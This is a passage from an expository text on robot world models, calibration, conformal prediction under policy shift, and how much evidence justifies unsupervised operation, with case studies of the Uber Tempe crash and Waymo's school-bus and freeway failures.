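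Where the errors occur also matters. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) tested a small V-JEPA model partway through its training on video from cameras worn by young children. They compared the error over the whole picture with the error at the spot where the impossible event happened. The two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right by the usual whole-picture measure, 19 were right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. The model was right less than half the time by either measure, so the result is more useful as a warning about the test than as evidence about better models.

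The same warning applies to world models for control. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that such a model's prediction error rose when an object jumped to another place. Hristov and colleagues found that the error also rose when they gave the model the wrong action, which shows that it uses the action to predict. But the error rose when they changed only an object's colour, too, so a large error alone doesn't show that the model has detected a physical impossibility.

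### Comparing generated videos with real ones

Researchers can also have a model continue a video and compare the result with what really happened. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark of this kind with 66 experiments involving solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. A video generator receives a description and either the start of a recording or a single image from it, then produces the next five seconds. A program measures whether movement happens in the right place, at the right time and to the right extent. The team filmed every experiment twice, so the difference between the two recordings shows how close a perfect prediction could be expected to get.

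When the benchmark first appeared in 2025, the best generator scored 29.5 percent, according to the project's page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*. Those generators are now out of date, and the scores also had problems. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the 198 test videos and found unclear descriptions for 69 of them. One description said that a paintbrush was on a rotating platform, when the brush itself was rotating. In 59 videos, movements unrelated to the experiment affected the score. After correcting these faults and changing the scoring, they ranked six newer generators, including Sora 2, under both the old and new versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.46, so roughly a quarter of the pairs of generators changed places.

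Better generators will probably score higher, though *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes accurate physical simulation as an unresolved challenge. Even a perfect score would only show that a generator predicts these 66 experiments well. The orbit results give us reason to doubt that such a generator would also have learned the underlying laws.

### An experiment that could decide

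To test whether having the law matters, researchers would need to change something the networks haven't seen change. They could first push one of Liu's simulated planets. If a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 suddenly speeds up by 10 percent, it moves onto an ellipse that reaches out to 1.53, and its orbital period rises from 6.3 to 8.9. The networks trained on both kinds of orbit, so only the switch is new. The two-position network should recover once it has two readings from after the push. The 100-position network would still have dozens of readings from the old orbit and would probably do worse for a while. If the researchers doubled the sun's mass instead, the two-position network should fail.

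The push alone wouldn't show whether the network used the force, because the short context could explain the quick recovery either way. A better experiment would train many networks with the same context and equal accuracy on ordinary orbits, but different $R^2$ values for the force. Before the planets are pushed, someone would estimate the probability that each network will recover, first from its accuracy on ordinary orbits alone and then with the probe's $R^2$ as well.

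If the second set of probabilities had the better Brier score on enough networks, the claim that a network contains the law would add information beyond its record. If the second set scored no better, and increasing the internal force signal did not change the predicted paths, defenders of compact prediction could fairly say that the law had added nothing. Engineers could run the same experiment on robots with equally good lifting records by probing each one for friction and then changing the paint.

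## What happens to calibration and accuracy when a robot acts on its predictions

A robot uses its predictions to choose its actions, so they affect which situations it meets, whereas the networks that learned to predict orbits had no effect on the planets. Engineers usually check a world model on a log from an earlier policy. Once the robot plans with the model, it meets a different mix of situations, and a model that was calibrated on the log may not be calibrated on these.

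Suppose a model predicts a range for how far a box will swing as the arm lifts it. The range contains the actual swing in 95 percent of slow lifts and 45 percent of fast ones. The people who recorded the log lifted slowly nine times in ten, so coverage on the log is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. If a planner uses the same model, arm and boxes but lifts fast nine times in ten to save time, coverage falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.50.

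Planning also tends to select actions whose chance of success the model overestimates. Suppose the robot compares 20 grasps, each of which would succeed 70 percent of the time. The model's estimates are right on average, so an engineer who checked all 20 would find no bias, but each has a random error of about 10 percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 89 percent, so the robot will forecast 89 percent success for the grasps it chooses and achieve 70 percent.

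### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed, turns any model's predictions into ranges with guaranteed coverage. The engineer takes recorded lifts that the model did not train on and gives each a score, here the gap between the predicted and the actual swing. Suppose there are 99 lifts and the 90th smallest gap is 4 centimetres. For the next lift, the *prediction set* is every swing within 4 centimetres of the model's prediction. In symbols,

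$$C(x) = \{\,y : r(x,y) \le q\,\}$$

where $x$ is the information available before the outcome, $y$ is a possible outcome, $r$ is the score and $q$ is the cutoff of 4 centimetres.

The set contains the actual outcome at least 90 percent of the time if the old lifts and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the 100 lifts was equally likely. The new gap is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, because its larger gaps produce wider sets.

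A new policy breaks exchangeability. If the old lifts were mostly slow and the new one is fast, the new gap will probably rank among the largest, and a cutoff of 4 centimetres will be too small.

### Reweighting old data for a new policy

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, restore the guarantee by making some recorded cases count for more than others. The weight of a case is the ratio of how often it arises under the new policy to how often it arose under the old one:

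$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often a policy reaches state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ there. If both policies start from the same states, only the second factor is needed for the first action. After that, the policies also reach different states, because fast lifts leave boxes in different positions than slow ones.

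In the example, a fast lift has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a slow one has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. In a log of 90 slow lifts and 10 fast ones, the slow lifts therefore weigh 10 in total and the fast ones 90. The cutoff must be large enough to include cases with at least 90 percent of the total weight. That total also includes the weight of the new lift, whose error the method treats as unlimited because its outcome is not yet known. If fast lifts have the largest errors, the cutoff for a new fast lift has to include all ten fast lifts in the log. If the old policy had made only eight fast lifts in a hundred, the new fast lift alone would have more than a tenth of the total weight, and the range would have no limit.

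An engineer can estimate the weights before seeing any outcomes under the new policy. She collects equal numbers of situations from the two policies and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier predicts with probability $h$ that a situation came from the new policy, its weight is $h/(1-h)$. For a fast lift, $h$ should be 0.9, which again gives a weight of 9.

Errors in the weights reduce the guarantee by a known amount. The estimated weights describe a mix of situations $\hat Q$ that may differ from the true mix $Q$. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage is at least

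$$0.90 - \mathrm{TV}(Q, \hat Q)$$

for sets that aim at 90 percent. The *total variation*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to the same event.

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a frozen world model (one they did not train further). The model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image from two earlier images and the arm's movement. They had 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a Franka robot arm picked, pushed and folded things. The model's errors were larger when the arm moved further, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers therefore favoured small movements when drawing calibration cases from the 192 transitions, and large movements when drawing test cases.

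| Total variation between the two mixes | Coverage of ordinary 90% sets | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, ordinary sets covered only 55.0 percent of outcomes, and reweighting with learned weights brought coverage back to 90.9 percent. Reweighting also makes the cutoff less certain, because when a few cases carry most of the weight, 500 draws give about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones (last column). Capping the weights at 5 made the estimate steadier but corrected for the wrong mix of cases, and coverage fell to 83.8 percent.

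### What the repair assumes

This is strong evidence that the formula works under controlled conditions, but the robot never carried out a new policy. Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling recorded data, so each movement had the same outcome in both mixes. The classifier also received the size of the movement, the one feature that defined the shift. An engineer with a real planner would have to find out which features had changed.

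The 90.9 percent is an average over situations. The method uses nearly the same cutoff for every movement in the experiment, and large movements tend to have larger errors, so misses are probably concentrated among the large movements. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time, so it doesn't establish how often a whole rollout will be right.

The result gives some support to the view that a claim of understanding adds nothing to accurate statistics. Calibration failed because the mix of situations was new, and arithmetic on the old data was enough to repair it, with no need to change the model or ask whether it understood anything.

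But the repair depends on an assumption about mechanism, which Mittal and Gupta write as

$$P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X)$$

The outcome $Y$ must have the same probabilities under both policies, given the same situation and action $X$. If glossy paint makes boxes slip, this condition fails, and how much the probabilities differ cannot be estimated by weighting lifts of boxes with matt paint.

The engineer also has to decide what $X$ includes. After the red and blue paint are swapped, a robot that records only colour sees as many red boxes as before, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing, although the robot's forecasts are now badly wrong. If $X$ includes both colour and how heavy each box is, the old log contains no light red boxes to reweight. Reweighting works if the engineer leaves colour out, but to do that safely she has to know that paint doesn't affect lifting. Defenders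 of the intervention view call this sort of knowledge understanding, and in this case the engineer has it, not the robot.

Acting on the repaired ranges can also change the mix of slow and fast lifts again. A cautious planner may return to slow lifts once the ranges for fast ones are wider, and the engineer then needs new weights.

### Learning to walk inside a world model

A policy trained entirely on rollouts may move much further from the data than a planner choosing between two speeds, which stays fairly close to it. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained such policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and the Unitree G1, a humanoid.

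Li's team built a model that takes the last 32 sets of body measurements and joint commands, about two thirds of a second of motion, and predicts the next measurements. They trained it to predict eight steps in a row from its own outputs, so that it would learn from the kind of input it gets in a rollout. The usual method, *teacher forcing*, has the model predict each step from the true previous one. After training the model, the team trained policies on rollouts of a hundred steps.

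The policies worked on the physical robots without further training. Li and colleagues report that the policies followed speed commands reliably and stayed stable after unexpected impacts. They measured a "real tracking reward" of 0.90 for both their own policy and one trained in a conventional physics simulator. The world model had learned from 6 million simulated transitions, while the conventional policy used 250 million. Li's team still considers well-tuned policies from good physics simulators better overall.

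Early in training, the model predicted higher rewards than the true ones because the policy was exploiting small errors in the model. The gap narrowed as training went on. Li's team limited this exploitation by first training the world model on simulated data. They warn that when the model and policy both start from scratch, the policy can exploit the model's errors badly enough to make training unstable.

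In a follow-up, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tried to keep the policy away from such errors when it could learn only from recorded data. They gave the model five prediction heads, each of which predicts the next state, and subtracted the disagreement between them from the reward:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With a small penalty, the policy earned high rewards in rollouts but failed badly outside the model. In some cases the robot couldn't walk at all. A large penalty kept the policy so close to familiar movements that it learned little. The best results came from a penalty in between.

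The team says this produced the first walking policy learned entirely from recorded data through a world model and then used on a physical robot. Lu and colleagues list both papers as workshop papers.

### The right order at the wrong scale

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined the code, data and trained ANYmal model that Li's team released. Singh first rebuilt the model and confirmed that the rebuild gave exactly the same outputs.

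The audit supports the team's main claim about training. With teacher forcing, the error was about 10 percent lower one step ahead, but twice as high after 100 steps and five times as high after 368. Comparing the methods only one step ahead would therefore have favoured teacher forcing.

Predictions on which the heads disagreed more tended to have larger errors. At 100 steps, or two seconds of motion, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both put the predictions in the same order.

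The disagreement was a poor guide to how wrong the predictions were. If it were a calibrated standard deviation and the errors followed a bell curve, 68 percent of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation (one *sigma*) of the prediction, but only 4.6 percent did. To cover 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps.

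Part of the reason is that the heads are not very independent. Each shares 89 percent of its parameters with the others, and during a rollout they all receive the same averaged prediction as their next input. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent.

A planner could use the ranking as it is to avoid the less reliable of two routes, but it would need the size of the error to stay 5 centimetres from a wall. The reward penalty also needs a consistent scale. If the disagreement were always too small by the same factor, a larger $\lambda$ would correct it, but no single $\lambda$ can correct a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31 during a rollout.

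A statistical correction also fixed part of this problem. Singh fitted one multiplier for each rollout length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought one-sigma coverage within ten percentage points of its target at every length tested. Large errors were still more common than the corrected estimate implied. At 100 steps, two sigma covered 84 percent of outcomes instead of the expected 95 percent.

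Each head also predicts a standard deviation of its own, which is supposed to measure how much the robot's motion varies by chance. Li's team found it to be low and concluded that there was little chance variation. Singh traced the low value to the way the code trains it. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the actual outcome. For a predicted mean $\mu$, a predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ and an outcome $y$, the average penalty is

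$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The second term is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the robot is, so training pushed the standard deviation towards zero. After training, it was 1,827 times smaller than the head's one-step prediction error. Its low value was therefore not evidence that the robot had little noise.

### Better predictions and worse walking

Singh also tested whether better predictions lead to better policies. Since the study had no physical robot, Singh built a physics model of ANYmal by hand and confirmed that the policy Li's team had released could walk in it. Singh trained the released world model a little further on data from this physics model, saved 18 copies from different points in several training runs, and trained two or three new policies inside each copy. Singh counted a copy as failed if most of the policies trained in it scored below 0.15 on a walking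 scale where standing still scores 0.069 and the team's policy scores 0.942.

All 18 copies predicted the physics model's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to make a copy fail. The three copies Singh picked for having the lowest one-step error all failed.

All 18 copies had lower errors than the original on short forecasts, but only two did at 100 steps, the length of the rollouts that the policies trained on. Defenders of the compact-prediction view can therefore reply that most of the copies were worse predictors at the length used for training. But the error at 100 steps didn't clearly identify the good copies either. Its rank correlation with walking was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.65, which is compatible with a useful relationship or with none.

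World models that Singh had trained earlier on the released recordings may help explain what went wrong. Policies from three of them had expected rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, against 2.1 for a policy from the original model, but the robot fell in every test of those three. Their simulated movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the team's own policy. The recordings contained no falls, so the models had no examples of when the robot would fall. Forecasts that always gave a fall zero probability would be perfectly calibrated on these recordings.

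Reweighting could not have fixed this, because it can make rare cases count for more only if they appear in the log at least once.

A different check did better. Singh ran the team's trusted policy inside the original model and each of the 18 copies, and measured how well the policy followed its speed commands. Ranking the models by this measure gave a rank correlation of 0.79 with the walking scores of the new policies. The check requires a policy that already works, and it may only measure how much each copy had changed from the original during further training.

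Singh worked alone on a 2017 laptop and tested one robot, with one trotting gait on flat ground, entirely in simulation. The physics model was Singh's own, the policies were trained only briefly, and the 18 copies were not independent cases because they all came from the same original. The audit therefore doesn't contradict the hardware results of Li's team. It does show that a model can become slightly more accurate at short range while the policies it produces become much worse.

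### When actions improve without better predictions

Training a robot to predict can also improve its performance for reasons unrelated to better predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the model might have to heat an apple and put it in the bin.

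The researchers trained one version with a reward for correctly predicting what the environment would show next. They trained a second version the same way, but with targets from unrelated moments, so it learned to predict the wrong things. A third received rewards at random.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
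| No such training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The version with the wrong targets made far worse predictions than the untrained model, but its single-attempt success rate improved 89 percent as much as that of the version with the right targets. When the prompt no longer listed the permitted commands, the version with the wrong targets succeeded on 14.5 percent of attempts, compared with 9.0 percent for the version with the right targets.

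All the trained versions considered alternative actions more often and spent less time repeating the same steps. Che and colleagues conclude that training changed how the model chose actions, regardless of what it learned about the household. The correct targets still helped a little when the commands were listed, so the result doesn't show that accurate prediction is useless.

The experiment used a fairly small language model and no physical robot. Its results also apply less to ANYmal, whose policy learned directly from the world model's rollouts. The experiment is mainly useful as a control. An engineer who says her robot acts better because it has learned how the world works should also train a copy on scrambled outcomes and measure how much of the improvement remains.

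### Why average accuracy can mislead

A world model is usually trained to maximize its average accuracy over the data, which may not be what a policy needs. Researchers call this *objective mismatch*. Training can improve the model's average accuracy while making its predictions worse in the few situations where the task depends on them.

Suppose one model's prediction of a cup's position is always off by 1 centimetre. A second model's is off by 0.5 centimetres 95 percent of the time and by 6 centimetres the remaining 5 percent, when the gripper closes on the cup. The second model's average error is lower, at 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.775 centimetres. But if the gripper can tolerate an error of up to 2 centimetres, the robot can pick up the cup only with the first model.

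Video world models seem especially prone to this. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction errors cluster around moving arms, the objects they handle, points of contact and hidden objects. These areas largely determine whether a grasp works, but they may take up so little of the image that errors in them barely affect an average over the whole frame.

The researchers trained a small network to predict where a video model's errors would be large. They used its output to choose which tasks needed more training data and to weight unreliable frames and patches more heavily in training. They report that this method gave better predictions and more consistent robot motion in the generated videos than several other ways of choosing the data. These results only measure the videos, so they don't show that a robot would complete more tasks.

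Both sides of the dispute over understanding can defend their views in light of objective mismatch. People who equate understanding with good prediction can say that the engineer averaged the model's accuracy over the wrong situations, and that a model accurate in the states the policy reaches would have worked well. Their critics can answer that nobody knows in advance which states those will be, because the policy doesn't exist until it has trained on the model. An engineer then needs some reason to trust the model beyond the accuracy of its past predictions, such as evidence that it represents friction or balance correctly.

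### Calibrating each part of a video

Alternatively, the model can estimate its own errors in each place. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, did this for models that generate video from a robot's planned actions. Such a model can produce a convincing video of something that wouldn't happen. In one example, the robot picks up a carrot that appears from nowhere.

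Their method adds a *probe*, a smaller network that reads the video model's internal activity. For each small part of the compressed video, it estimates the probability that the prediction error will be below a chosen threshold. One version trains the probe with the Brier score. If a part is accurate with probability $p$ and the probe outputs $q$, the average score is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, so training pushes the probe towards the true probability. Scores that are best when the prediction equals the true probability are called *proper scoring rules*. The loss that Singh found in the ANYmal code instead pushes the standard deviation towards zero.

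On held-out videos of a robot arm, Mei and colleagues found that the probabilities were well calibrated. A heat map made from them marked the carrot as unreliable, along with areas hidden behind the arm. But good calibration doesn't mean that the probabilities separate good predictions from bad ones well. Their correlation with the size of the error was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for a version that accepts any threshold. Both correlations are negative, as expected if higher confidence goes with smaller errors, but neither is strong.

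The team then recorded 50 new trajectories in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes: unfamiliar backgrounds, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects, and towels or toys attached to the gripper. The heat maps marked many of the resulting errors. Mei and colleagues report that the estimates stayed calibrated, but say the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

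Most of these changes affected how the scene looked. The team chose gripper attachments that would not noticeably alter how the robot moved, so the test provides little evidence about changes in mechanism, such as a slippery handle. The actions also came from recorded trajectories rather than from a planner that used the heat maps. A planner that searched for high-confidence futures could favour cases in which the probe was wrong, just as choosing the grasp with the highest predicted score out of 20 favours overestimates.

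## What evidence justifies letting a robot act unsupervised

A robot's estimate of its own errors becomes useful for safety once somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a warehouse robot comes to an aisle where people walk. It can drive across, or stop and wait for a person to wave it through. Stopping costs 1 unit of lost time and a collision costs 10,000. If the probability of a collision is $p$, driving across has an expected cost of $10{,}000\,p$, so the robot should proceed only when

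$$p < \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.0001$$

The robot needs only a calibrated probability to apply this rule. When its forecast for a crossing is 0.00005, driving across has an average loss of 0.5, half the loss from stopping. That average is the same whether the forecasts come from a causal model or an enormous lookup table.

Resolution determines how much time the robot saves. Suppose each stop counts as a loss of 1, each collision counts as a loss of 10,000, and a robot that never stopped would hit someone on 2 crossings in 10,000. A forecaster that always outputs 0.0002 is calibrated, but with it the robot stops every time, for a loss of 1 per crossing. Another calibrated forecaster outputs 0.00001 for the nine crossings in ten when the aisle is clear and 0.00191 for the rest. With this one, the robot stops only one time in ten. Its expected loss on a clear crossing is 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1,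 so the average loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

Tiny errors in these probabilities can greatly increase the expected loss. If the true collision rate in the clear aisle is 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the expected loss per crossing is 10, not 0.1. Yet the error adds only about a millionth to the Brier score for those crossings. A good overall score is therefore poor evidence for this decision, and somebody has to count the collisions among the crossings the robot rated as safe.

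### Thirty thousand crossings

If the robot's collision rate were 0.0001, the chance of $n$ crossings without a collision would be $0.9999^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $n$ is about 30,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 crossings without a collision. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. A single collision during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 crossings.

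An engineer who cares only about expected loss can accept less evidence. The rule used earlier for door pushes, $(r+1)/(n+2)$, gives an expected collision rate of 0.0001 after about 10,000 crossings without a collision.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the first calculation to self-driving cars. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If $R$ is the probability of driving a mile without a death and $C$ is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

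$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999999891} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

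Fleets have grown since then. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, driverless cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. At that pace they would reach 275 million early in 2027. But the calculation requires trials of the same kind, and Waymo keeps changing its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software that Waymo began releasing on 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November. In those eleven weeks the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles. Miles driven with older software count towards the total only if somebody can argue, from how the software works, that the update didn't make the cars more dangerous.

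### What knowledge of the mechanism could save

Suppose the warehouse robot hits a person only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss them. If each misses fewer than one person in 100, and the two fail independently, both miss fewer than one in 10,000. It takes about 300 failure-free trials to establish a rate below 0.01 for each sensor, so 600 trials could replace 30,000. (The two limits hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.)

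The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If dust blinds both sensors on one crossing in 1,000, they fail together at least ten times as often as the threshold allows. Yet 600 trials have a 55 percent chance of including no such crossing. The engineers can test for shared causes of failure directly by blowing dust at both sensors or cutting a power supply that the sensors share. A few such tests may reveal more than thousands of ordinary crossings, but only about shared causes that somebody has thought of.

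A claim of understanding can save trials in a similar way. Suppose an engineer says that the robot has a sound model of how people walk. Robots with such a model hit someone on one crossing in 100,000, and robots without it on one in 1,000. If she has a 0.9 chance of being right, the expected collision rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.000109$$

which is just above the threshold. After 1,000 crossings without a collision, Bayesian updating raises the probability that she is right to 0.96, and the expected rate falls to about 0.00005. Her claim and 1,000 crossings have taken the robot further below the threshold than 10,000 crossings would have done without the claim.

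All three numbers in that calculation need evidence. The 0.9 could come from her record with earlier robots, and the two collision rates from tests of robots with and without the model. If robots with a sound model actually hit someone on one crossing in 5,000, this robot is too dangerous to leave unsupervised. It would still have an 82 percent chance of completing the 1,000 crossings without a collision.

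### Safety cases

Engineers set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The main claim for the warehouse robot might be that it hits someone on fewer than one crossing in 10,000. The supporting claims might be that the scanner detects a person 10 metres away, that the robot can stop within 2 metres, and that the brakes engage if the power fails. Engineers test each of these separately and explain why together they establish the main claim.

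UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark or number of test miles. It includes long lists of hazards for developers to consider, and developers are expected to keep collecting data after deployment that could prove an assumption wrong. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken and the car works as intended, but its design is inadequate for the situation. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures and search for dangerous situations that nobody has yet listed.

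Test records can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw, if they are common enough to occur during testing. Causal arguments can also cover dangers that arise only in rare conditions, but somebody has to think of them first, so both kinds of evidence can miss a danger that is rare and unforeseen.

A long safety record can even make a safety argument worse. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

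### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how the car's software had classified her and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
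|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

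The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, and it could not calculate her speed from a single position. When a label lasted long enough, the software assigned her the usual goal for that kind of object, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to continue along its lane. The car approached at about 44 mph while its software switched between two wrong predictions. None of its equipment reported a fault, so this was the kind of failure that ISO 21448 addresses.

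Better calibration of the labels would have helped a little. The classifier changed labels so often that none was clearly the most likely, and a planner that received a probability for each label could have slowed down until the classification settled. But none of the labels came with a predicted path across the road, so even perfectly calibrated probabilities for "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" would have given almost no weight to the path the woman was taking.

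Discarding the history was an error about causes, because changing a computer's label for an object doesn't change how the object moves. The engineers could also have found this error by checking calibration, if they had grouped the path predictions by how recently the label had changed. They would presumably have found that many objects predicted to be stationary were moving. But anyone who thought of that grouping would probably have seen the design flaw already.

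The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might predict that such a person would cross, but only from her measured speed and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Recalibrating the predictions couldn't have added the missing goal. A better model of why people cross roads would have included it, and a look at the logs would also have revealed the need for it. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and that their training covered such crossings.

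Neither calibration nor a causal model would have helped with the last failure, because the fault was in the rule for acting on the prediction. With 1.2 seconds left, the software correctly predicted a collision. Its designers had worried that false alarms would cause hard braking, so they made it wait one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when that second began. After the wait, it was designed to brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force.

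In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica did brake before it hit a child. It had been travelling at 17 mph, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The speeds in the two crashes are too different to show how much the braking rule matters.

Uber later changed all three parts of the design. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and braked even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, this software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This is good evidence that the changes address this accident, but much weaker evidence that they would prevent an unfamiliar one, because the engineers knew in advance what the software would face.

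### A good average and a specific failure

Waymo has twice changed its cars' software or operations to address a failure, then had more failures of the same kind. The first case involved school buses, which drivers in the US must not pass while the stop arm is out. In September 2025, according to the recall report, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then went ahead before the arm had folded back. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA was examining whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

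The second failure was on freeways. NHTSA warned in a 2026 recall notice that Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

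Meanwhile, Waymo's overall record looked good. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes an analysis of federal data showing that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's own claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

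The ban could be reasonable even if all of these figures are right. Suppose a car encounters a closed construction zone once every 100,000 miles and drives into one in ten of them. That is one incursion per million miles, which will barely change the crash rate if few of the cars hit anything. But workers there still face a one in ten chance that an approaching car won't stop. The department judged the cars by situation. It let them keep driving on ordinary streets and will reopen the freeways when Waymo shows that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

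The published accounts don't establish whether the software failed to detect the closure, detected it and misjudged what it meant, or planned badly afterwards, so they aren't enough to conclude that the cars don't understand what a closed road is. The department could impose its ban without knowing which of these happened, but Waymo's engineers need to know because a change that handles only the layouts from May may fail on a different arrangement of cones.

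### Robots that ask for help

A robot can avoid some of these risks by stopping when it is unsure. Much of the recent work builds on KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction uses earlier scenes in which the right step is known to set a cutoff. The robot keeps every option above the cutoff, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. If the options get 0.5 and 0.4 and the cutoff is 0.2, both remain, so the robot asks which bowl.

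If the engineers aim for 90 percent, the remaining options include the right one in at least 90 percent of new scenes on average, as long as the new scenes are exchangeable with the earlier ones. The task succeeds only if the person also chooses correctly and the robot carries out the step.

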